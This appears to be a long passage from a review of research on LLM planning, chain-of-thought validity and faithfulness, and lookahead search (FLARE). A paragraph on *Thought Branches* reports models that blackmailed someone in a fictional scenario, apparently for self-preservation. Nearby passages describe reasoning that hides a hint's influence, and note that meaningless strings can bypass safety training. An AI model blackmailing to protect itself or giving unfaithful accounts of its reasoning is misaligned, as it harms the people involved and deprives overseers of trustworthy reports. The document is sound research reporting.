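
Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent could always do at least as well as an offline planner. Take any offline planner P, and build an agent around it as follows. The agent first makes four inspection calls, for the task overview, the objects, the actions and the current state. These give it all the information in the offline description. It then runs P internally, which yields either a plan π or a declaration that the task is unsolvable. The agent submits the declaration, or carries out π one action at a time and submits the result. Nothing in the simulator is random, so a plan that passes the offline check also works when the agent carries it out. If |π| is the number of actions in the plan, the agent succeeds whenever P does, provided that

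4 + |π| + 1 ≤ K.

Every successful offline plan in the experiment met this condition. So when an agent does worse than the same model offline, the cause must be how the loop presents the task, what the agent inspects, or when it commits to an action, not the simulator itself.

### What chain-of-thought added

The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved with each method, and the average number of tokens per attempt.

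| Method | Tokens (thousands) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.5 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.3 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2.9 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | 3.0 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | 7.1 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32.3 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
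| ReAct (online) | 25.6 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion (online) | 28.7 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic (online) | 45.1 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score from 57.5% to 77.5%, GPT-4o mini's from 12.5% to 27.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45% to 62.5%. No strategy, including chain-of-thought, helped Flash-Lite.

None of these gains is statistically secure. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with direct prompting, and failed one that it had solved. If chain-of-thought made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least this uneven would then be

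2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

That would be fairly convincing if it were the only test, but the researchers made 20 such comparisons offline, and chance alone could easily produce a p-value below 0.05 among that many. They applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 40 tasks, meeting that threshold takes a difference of at least 25 percentage points, and no strategy gained that much.

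A real gain of 15 or 20 points would usually have failed the same test, so this result is weak evidence that chain-of-thought is useless. Averaged over the four models, success rose from 35% to 47.5%. The most likely explanation is that chain-of-thought moderately helped three of the models, though each model attempted each task only once per method. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Average offline success ranged from 17% to 61% across models, but only from 28% to 48% across strategies.

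The checker also recorded where each plan first went wrong. Depending on the strategy, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at its turn, and these made up 89% of the failures. Far fewer plans ran to the end but missed the goal. The plans usually headed in a reasonable direction, but the models failed to track which actions were possible along the way. Longer plans were not always harder. For Logistics, the best combination of model and strategy solved all eight solvable tasks, including one that needs 63 actions, while no combination solved a 14-action Blocksworld task offline.

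### Search and self-criticism

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues plausibly that ordinary chain-of-thought suits planning badly because it follows a single line of reasoning, while planners often have to explore several paths and back out of dead ends. It illustrates this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Models shown chain-of-thought examples copied their style but often got the wrong answer. Tree of Thoughts should help because it keeps more than one path open.

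In the 2026 experiment it used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and lowered success for three of the four models. GPT-4o's success rate dropped from 57.5% to 42.5%. The search has no reliable test of whether an action is possible. The model that proposes the actions also scores them, so an impossible action can survive if the model overlooks the problem twice. The search also covers at most 18 actions, in six stages of up to three, and the model writes the rest of a longer plan in one go.

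Tree of Thoughts has done better elsewhere. Bohnet and colleagues used it with Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, to plan trips and schedule meetings. With few examples in the prompt, it made the model competitive with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Having copies of the model debate the answer did the same without explicit search. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that considering several solutions may matter more than how the model considers them. These tasks ask for an itinerary or meeting time that satisfies a list of constraints. They may suit Tree of Thoughts better than long sequences in which every action changes what is possible next.

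Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as direct prompting and never improved on it by more than five points. This was a weak test of self-criticism, however. The prompt limited the critique to wrong names, wrong arguments and formatting errors, because earlier work had found models unreliable at judging their own plans. Only 1.3% of offline outputs for solvable tasks were malformed. The usual error was an impossible action, which the models were not allowed to report.

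### Agents that act without looking

Every model did worse online than offline. The best online agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40% of the solvable tasks. Offline, GPT-4o solved 77.5% with chain-of-thought and 57.5% with no reasoning. The proof rules out the simulator as the cause, so something about the loops must have made the models plan worse.

The instructions warned that one impossible action would end the attempt, and told the agent to check the current state when unsure. Agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, and never checked it in 58% of the attempts that included any action. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the attempts on solvable tasks.

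The agents' failure to look at the state cannot be the whole explanation, because offline planners never look at it either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. That would explain the gap, but they did not run the plan-first agent from their proof, which would have been the natural test. All three loops wrote thoughts, so the experiment does not show whether ReAct would have done better or worse without writing them.

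Adding a memory or a critic changed how the agents failed more than how often they failed. Reflexion never beat ReAct. The share of attempts that ended in an impossible action was almost the same with Critic (66%) as without it (67%). Another 15% of Critic's attempts ran out of calls, because every rejected proposal used one up. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state, so it was unlikely to detect what the agent had missed.

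The rule about impossible actions makes these results hard to compare with ReAct's original ones. In ALFWorld, an impossible action only produces the message "Nothing happens", and the agent can try something else. Treating errors as fatal is a reasonable way to model actions like switching off a live server, but it removes one of the main advantages of acting step by step. The researchers acknowledge that a simulator that only reported such errors would favour the online agents.

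### Tasks with no solution

The researchers made each unsolvable task by changing a small detail of a solvable one. For instance, they removed the only truck in the destination city, or asked for a tower whose blocks rest on one another in a circle. Every prompt explained how to declare a task unsolvable, and the models made that declaration in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Thirteen of the 22 correct declarations offline came from a single Gripper task, in which the robot's grippers can never pick up a ball.

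The models wrongly declared a task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 attempts on solvable tasks, so they were not making these declarations at random. They treated almost every task as solvable. The better planners, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made 27 of the 32 correct declarations, but no method identified more than four of the ten unsolvable tasks with any model.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models. Frontier models now write valid plans with hundreds of actions, so they must track preconditions far better than GPT-4o did. These 1,800 attempts cannot show whether current models also check the state more often or give up when they should.

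### Trained reasoning and a scratchpad

The July 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which takes its questions about parts of planning from the ACPBench-Hard benchmark, makes a similar comparison with newer models, though smaller than the frontier systems. The models were Qwen3.5 in five sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8 27B, three Gemma 4 models and two Granite 3.3 models.

The researchers tested each model under up to three conditions. For direct answers, they switched off its thinking mode and showed it examples with answers only. For chain-of-thought, they switched thinking on and showed it examples that included reasoning. In the scratchpad condition, the model ran as an agent inside OpenCode, an open-source agent program, and kept files listing the states left to explore, the states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

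Qwen3.5-27B answered 47.8% of 800 questions correctly when it answered directly, 62.0% with chain-of-thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. With that many questions, the 14-point gain from chain-of-thought is too large to be due to chance. It is close to the average gain in the October experiment, but the two gains are not quite comparable because here the models used reasoning they had learned in training. Again, a more elaborate method, this time the scratchpad, did worse than plain chain-of-thought. The scratchpad did no better than chain-of-thought for seven of the eight models on which it ran properly.

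Huang and colleagues also sorted the questions by how much they depend on reachability and landmarks, where chain-of-thought had helped little. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell steeply along this scale:

| Questions, by difficulty on this scale | Chain-of-thought | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Second quarter | 89.0% | 78.5% |
| Third quarter | 54.5% | 38.5% |
| Hardest quarter | 5.5% | 1.0% |

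A further experiment shows that the same model has difficulty working out which facts can become true. On 130 questions about reachable states, it scored 56.9% with chain-of-thought and 70.0% when given a complete, verified list of those facts. When it had to write a Python program to work out the possibilities itself, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs misdescribed the task or explored it wrongly. Across all 1,040 questions, its programs found the right possibilities 325 times, and the final answer was correct each time.

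The list had to be complete. A partial list lowered accuracy to 36.9%, from 55.4% in the same set-up with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The model apparently treated anything missing from the list as impossible.

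## Models trained on wrong reasoning that still give right answers

If chain-of-thought raises a model's accuracy, the obvious explanation is that the reasoning is sound and the model follows it. Researchers at Arizona State University tested this by training small models to solve mazes, and gave some of them reasoning that belonged to entirely different mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, report that these models did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and sometimes much better. The result bears on three claims that people often run together:

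- Writing extra tokens before the answer helps a model.
- The meaning of those tokens helps.
- The tokens report how the model reached its answer.

Each claim can be true without the next.

### A search that leaves a record

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard program for finding shortest paths. In a maze made of square cells, it gives each cell n that it discovers a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

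where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. Valmeekam and colleagues used the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps the cells it has discovered on an "open list". It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, moves it to a "closed list", and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the path. Because the estimate is never too high, that path is the shortest one.

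The program can print a line every time it adds a cell to the open list ("create") or moves one to the closed list ("close"). Each line gives the cell's two coordinates, then g and h. Suppose the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5), and walls leave only a short passage and one side branch:

| Line of the record | Open list afterwards, with scores |
|---|---|
| create 1 3 c0 c3 | (1,3): 3 |
| close 1 3 c0 c3 | empty |
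| create 1 4 c1 c2 | (1,4): 3 |
| create 1 2 c1 c4 | (1,4): 3 and (1,2): 5 |
| close 1 4 c1 c2 | (1,2): 5 |
| create 1 5 c2 c1 | (1,5): 3 and (1,2): 5 |
| close 1 5 c2 c1 | (1,2): 5 |
| create 2 5 c3 c0 | (2,5): 3 and (1,2): 5 |
| close 2 5 c3 c0 | (1,2): 5 |

The path is (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5). A* never had to explore the side branch at (1,2).

Such a record, called a trace, can serve as training text. The model reads the maze, writes a trace, then writes the path. *Beyond A\** (2024) introduced this format and found that models trained on traces beat much larger models trained only on answers, except when training data was plentiful. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the models wrote thousands of tokens without an error.

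The format also makes the text checkable, unlike most ordinary chain-of-thought. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. In the example above, it would reject "close 1 6" because no earlier line put (1,6) on the open list. It also rejects traces that enter a wall, jump to a non-adjacent cell, never reach the goal, or lead to a different path from the model's answer. A path doesn't have to be the shortest to count as correct.

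### Correct traces, swapped traces and no traces

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, with no earlier training. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. For some models, the training data included only the mazes and their answers, and for others it also included correct traces. For the "swapped" models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze had its own correct answer but another maze's trace.

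One set of models trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. Another trained on "Searchformer-style" mazes, which have randomly scattered walls and may have loops. The tests covered 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while Drunkard mazes look like caves with open chambers. Each column heading in the table gives one model's training. The numbers are the percentage of mazes solved, followed in brackets by the percentage of those correct answers that had a valid trace.

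| Test mazes | Wilson, answers only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Searchformer-style, correct traces | Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
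| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

On mazes of the type they had trained on, the swapped Wilson model roughly matched the one trained on correct traces, and the swapped Searchformer-style model scored 33 points higher than its counterpart. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, usually because they began searching from a cell that wasn't the start. When the researchers repeated the Searchformer-style training from different random weights, the swapped model again scored higher, 86.8% to 64.9%.

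Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer after an invalid trace, and this was more common on harder mazes. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of the mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just over half of those correct answers had a valid trace.

Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a model benefits from traces that follow a consistent pattern, whether or not the traces are about the problem.

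### Reinforcement learning and trace length

The researchers then trained the models on 10,000 new mazes with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The accuracy of the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The version trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% accuracy but still never wrote a valid trace. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and validity stayed at around 98%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always damage the traces, but a reward based only on the answer doesn't favor valid traces over invalid ones.

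Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether the models wrote more for harder mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of A*'s trace. Across all the test mazes, the linear correlation between difficulty and output length was 0.008 for the Wilson model and 0.197 for the Searchformer-style model. On 100 grids with no maze, the Wilson model found a correct path in only five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

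The paper's conclusion that trace length is largely unrelated to difficulty is too strong. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's traces got longer as difficulty increased, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was close to zero on Searchformer-style mazes, but the model solved none of those, so those lengths only describe how it fails. The experiment does show that a long trace may be a sign of an unfamiliar problem rather than a hard one.

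### The argument against calling it thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues built a general argument on these results in *Position* (2025), a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They object to calling the tokens before an answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They think these terms are wishful, have little evidence behind them, make people trust wrong answers, and lead researchers into unproductive work.

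They also collect evidence from tasks other than mazes. In one of the group's other experiments, Llama and Qwen models learned to answer questions from examples that paired correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and they outperformed models trained on examples with correct reasoning. In another, reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved a smaller model the most, but people rated them the least interpretable. In a third study, people saw answers they could not check themselves, and they accepted more wrong answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

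DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in which its model wrote "aha" partway through a solution and changed course. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks a change of mental state, while the model's next step differs only in having one more token in its input. That is true, but the extra token can change everything the model writes afterwards.

As an alternative, they suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text PA that makes the model more likely to succeed:

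P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone).

Training teaches the model to write such additions for itself, and nothing requires them to make sense to a person. Meaningless strings of characters can already bypass models' safety training. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to jog one's memory. The idea is plausible, but the inequality can't be used to tell this process from ordinary reasoning, because a correct derivation also makes success more likely.

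Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the reasoning tokens help and that some of them may have a meaning people can understand, but they deny that users can rely on that meaning. Their claim doesn't cover an agent's calls to outside tools, which the tools must be able to process. They recommend deciding whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself, which is good advice even if the reasoning turns out to be meaningful.

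### From small maze models to large ones

The maze experiments show that text can help a model without being about the problem, but they don't show that large reasoning models write text of this kind. The swapped models wrote irrelevant text because their training examples contained nothing else. Reinforcement learning instead makes a large model more likely to write whatever text tends to precede correct answers, which may well include correct reasoning.

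The answer-only model's 10% score is partly a result of how it was trained, so comparing against it overstates the value of a swapped trace. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) trained a model of only 8 million parameters to predict several steps of the path. It solved 85.5% of 30 by 30 mazes without writing any trace, compared with 13.3% for a larger model trained to predict just the next token. A transformer can evidently solve such mazes without intermediate text, so a useless trace needn't hurt its accuracy much.

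Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and traces written in English. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
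| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces took the larger model from 1.3% to 98.0% on Wilson mazes, which the paper calls largely consistent with the small models' results. Training on answers alone produced a similar gain. Swapped traces gave essentially no benefit over answers alone, and they did considerably worse on Drunkard mazes. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, so the meaning of the traces did help this larger model on some unfamiliar mazes.

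A follow-up on school mathematics shows where irrelevant text is no longer enough. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, trained small models on computer-generated word problems. In one problem, the number of organs in a salt marsh depends on the number of manatees there and the number of organs in each. A program can check the working because it has a record of which quantities each step should use. Training problems needed up to 15 operations.

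Models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of such problems correctly overall, but their accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations rose. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. With 20 to 23 operations, they scored 16% to 17%, about what a model would get by always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces scored between 83% and 58% on the same problems.

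This pattern fits the limit that He and colleagues proved for filler text. A trace from another problem can't store this problem's intermediate results, so the model has to solve the problem without having them written down. It can do this for short problems and apparently for many mazes.

Puduppully and colleagues also found that "invalid" covers very different kinds of text. A model trained on traces with 10% shuffling wrote no valid traces, yet it scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, against 58.0% for the model trained on intact traces. Light shuffling probably left most of the information in place. With 30% shuffling, the score fell to 27.8%. Even the model trained on intact traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. More than half of those had correct formatting and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities, which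 a human reader could easily miss.

### Deleting and editing steps

Erasing or scrambling a model's whole chain-of-thought, as He and colleagues did, shows that the content affects the answer. Replacing one step with a specific alternative is more informative, because the experimenter can predict the new answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with puzzles about made-up entities. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model follows a chain of two to six facts, writing down the entity it reaches at each step. The researchers replaced one of these entities, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B gave the new answer predicted from the replacement in 88.2% of cases. Irrelevant text could not have this effect, so the model was using the content of the step.

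They then left the text unchanged and replaced the network's internal activity at that step with activity from a run that had reached the other entity. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they did the same at random positions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, especially in long chains, where the rate fell to 30%. They used simple lookups and told the model to write every step, so the rates may be lower for reasoning that a model writes unprompted.

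Longer reasoning contains a good deal of padding. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, studied eleven open models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly altered the numbers in a step s and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact (N) and once with those altered too (S). The step's score is

½(|N| + |S|).

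In Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, about 35% of steps on a set of mathematics problems scored almost zero. In Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Some steps therefore matter a great deal, but a reader can't easily tell which ones.

A step with a low score may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer at once, so a step that sets up later work gets little credit. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with letting the model continue. For each sentence in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model had to answer at once, but when it could continue, the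 most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

Deleting a single step often has no visible effect because the reasoning repeats itself. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models can usually recover the answer from the other steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and false mathematical facts into the reasoning of nine open models. The models nearly always recovered on problems they could already solve, but sometimes only after writing more than three times as much. That they had to repair the reasoning suggests they don't ignore their own text.

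One of their results does support Kambhampati and colleagues. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy. The rewording removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models catch mistakes. Wording can evidently matter as well as meaning.

### Useful text and faithful text

Text that a model uses may still give a misleading account of how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes valid reasoning, whose steps are correct, from faithful reasoning, which explains how the model reached its answer. The maze checker tests validity, and it provides direct evidence about faithfulness only when the trace and the answer disagree. This happened in 8% of the responses from the Wilson model trained on correct traces, where the trace followed the rules of A* to one path but the model gave another.

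Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show that the same piece of reasoning can contain both real causes of a decision and misleading explanations for it. They used a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models blackmailed someone, apparently to protect themselves. The researchers deleted sentences from the reasoning and, because models often restate a deleted idea later, kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail changed the outcome substantially, but removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference. A reader who took those statements as the motive would probably have been wrong.

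In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected cases where the model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the beginning of its original reasoning. The more of this reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The reasoning carried the hint's influence from one sentence to the next.

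All these editing experiments used open models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw reasoning of their leading models, so outside researchers can't run the same tests on those models. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company released only a summary of its chain-of-thought, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model was "reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its chain-of-thought. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, told the magazine that reinforcement learning probably gives models little incentive to write faithful reasoning.

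## Step-by-step choice compared with looking ahead

A model can make full use of its written reasoning and still choose badly if it considers only how good each action looks at the moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language-model agents generally choose this way. They say that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, and that better prompts, wider search and reinforcement learning cannot turn it into planning. They support this with three proofs and with a search method, FLARE, that did considerably better than step-by-step choice on questions about a network of facts. The proofs are sound, but they apply to agents that choose by a score that may ignore consequences, and a chain-of-thought probably does not always work like that.

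### The door that looks right

The proofs use tasks without any randomness. Each action brings a reward, which may be zero, and the return R is the total reward over a run of H actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent also has a score û(s, a) for how good action a looks in state s, such as how plausible the model finds it as a next step. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest score:

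π_greedy(s) = arg maxₐ û(s, a).

Suppose an agent is trying to leave a building whose doors lock behind it, and doors that face the exit get higher scores. The east door faces the exit but leads to a sealed room. The west door faces away from the exit but leads to a room with a way out, which is worth 10.

| Action | Score û | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East door | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
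| West door | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy policy takes the east door and earns nothing.

Beam search keeps several partial paths. At each step it extends them all and retains the B paths with the highest total scores, where B is the width of the beam. A beam of width 2 would keep both doors here. But if the building has another east-facing door, with a score of 0.8 and another sealed room behind it, the beam keeps the two east doors and drops the west door before the reward behind it is added to the path's score.

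Lookahead simulates what follows from each action and adds up the rewards. The east door gives 0 + 0 = 0 and the west door gives 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent goes west, whatever the scores were.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of each result:

- Suppose û(s, a) > û(s, b) for two actions in some state. Then for any H ≥ 2 and any M > 0, there is a task in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M.
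- For any beam width B and any M > 0, there is a task with a single best path, worth M, that beam search drops after the first action. It then earns 0.
- There are tasks in which every policy that uses only û earns 0, while a policy that looks one step ahead earns the maximum.

The paper builds these tasks specifically for its proofs. For the greedy policy, the task is the two-door building with 10 replaced by M. For beam search, the task has B + 1 bad actions with a score of 1 and one good action with a score of 0, so bad actions fill the whole beam. The proof about lookahead also uses the two-door task. "One step ahead" here means simulating the action and the one after it. An appendix to the paper counts differently, so that a depth of 1 covers only the immediate reward. At that depth, the agent would see two zeros in this example, so it would need a depth of 2.

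The same kind of construction also defeats lookahead. If every reward arrives just after the simulation stops, an agent that looks k steps ahead sees no difference between the actions and falls back on the misleading score. Wang and colleagues show that it can then fall short of the best return by at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 actions, an agent that looks three steps ahead can lose three times the largest reward. Lookahead therefore moves the blind spot further away but doesn't remove it.

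### How FLARE chooses an action

FLARE stands for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation". It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. The agent goes through the following steps each time it has to act:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for the current state, and later for each new state that the search reaches.
2. A program simulates a path of up to three actions through these states.
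3. A language model scores the whole path by comparing it with others. If the path closely resembles one that already has a score, the program reuses that score.
4. The program passes the score back to every action on the path. The value Q(s, a) of an action is the average score of the simulated paths that include it.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest value. It then starts again from the state it has reached.

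While simulating, the program has to divide its effort between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ),

where N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts the times the program has tried the action there, and c is 1.4. Suppose the program has visited a state ten times. It has tried one action eight times, with an average score of 0.6, and another action twice, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives about 1.31 for the first action and 1.63 for the second, so the next simulation tries the weaker-looking action. This affects only what the program explores. The agent's actual move depends on Q alone.

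Wang and colleagues describe their contribution as more conceptual than algorithmic, and others had already combined this kind of search with language models. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA-33B both proposed actions and predicted their results. This method solved 64% of Blocksworld tasks of two, four and six steps on average, while chain-of-thought solved almost none. However, the program offered the model only actions that were possible in each state, which ruled out the most common error in this kind of task.

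### Questions about a graph of facts

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities connected by relations. To find who governs the country where a composer was born, an agent might start at the composer and follow the links "born in", "country" and "head of government". The questions came from three collections, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), WebQSP and GrailQA. Most WebQSP questions need one or two links, while CWQ questions typically need two to four.

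The researchers compared four ways of choosing links and kept the rest of the agent the same. Single-step choice takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps eight paths. Simple lookahead simulates two steps for each link but builds no tree. The fourth method is FLARE, described above. The accuracy figures below are averages over two existing agent programs, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, each run with four models: two sizes of Llama, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

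| | Single step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Traps taken at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Right answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

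FLARE did best with every model and both programs. In Plan-on-Graph, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.9% on CWQ with FLARE, higher than the 68.6% GPT-4o scored with single-step choice. In Think-on-Graph, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE and GPT-4o with single-step choice both scored about 58%.

A "trap" is a first link that has one of the best immediate scores but leads somewhere much worse than another available link does. It may cut the agent off from the answer or make the route much longer. The methods the researchers compared performed equally well when the agent was forced to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when it was forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice matters a lot. The difference in trap rates is less surprising, because single-step choice selects links by their immediate score and traps are defined partly by scoring high.

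The trap and recovery rates can't come from the same set of questions as the accuracy figures. On WebQSP, beam search took a trap 69.9% of the time and found the right answer after only 12.9% of its first errors. At those rates its accuracy could be at most 39%, but it averaged 81.8%. The trap and recovery rates probably come from a harder set of questions, selected because they contained traps, so they overstate how often the agent goes wrong on ordinary questions.

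FLARE uses many tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B in Think-on-Graph, it used an average of about 21,000 tokens for planning (29,000 on CWQ, 21,000 on WebQSP and 13,000 on GrailQA). To reach a similar accuracy, the search needed 61,000 tokens without the limit on proposed actions and 34,000 without reusing scores. Single-step choice used far fewer tokens but gained almost nothing from being allowed more. Beam search and simple lookahead improved with more tokens at first, then levelled off below FLARE, so FLARE's advantage does not come just from using more tokens.

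The conditions were unusually favourable to search. For every question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer. The program could also simulate following any link and see exactly where it led. An agent on the open web has neither advantage. It may be searching in the wrong place, and it usually finds out what an action does only by taking it. Wang and colleagues chose this setting to separate bad decisions from missing information, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish how well the method would work in more open environments.

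Wang and colleagues read 50 failed attempts for each method and collection. Most failures of single-step choice and beam search began with an early move that looked good but did harm. FLARE's failures more often involved looping or stopping too soon.

### Whether a chain-of-thought is greedy

The conclusion that "reasoning is not planning" follows from these results only if chain-of-thought is treated as a greedy policy. But a chain-of-thought can also look ahead by describing the consequences of each choice. In the building with the locking doors, a model with a map could write that the east door leads to a sealed room and the west door to a way out, and then choose the west door. The graph experiments don't test this kind of lookahead, because the single-step agent chose by immediate score and none of the four models was a reasoning model.

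Greedy choice isn't always short-sighted, either. The proofs fix the score first and then construct a task in which that score is wrong. They say nothing about how often a real model's preferences are wrong. Suppose the score is instead the highest total reward still obtainable after an action, which researchers write as Q*:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. This gives the east door 0 and the west door 10, and an agent that simply takes the higher number makes the best possible choice at every step.

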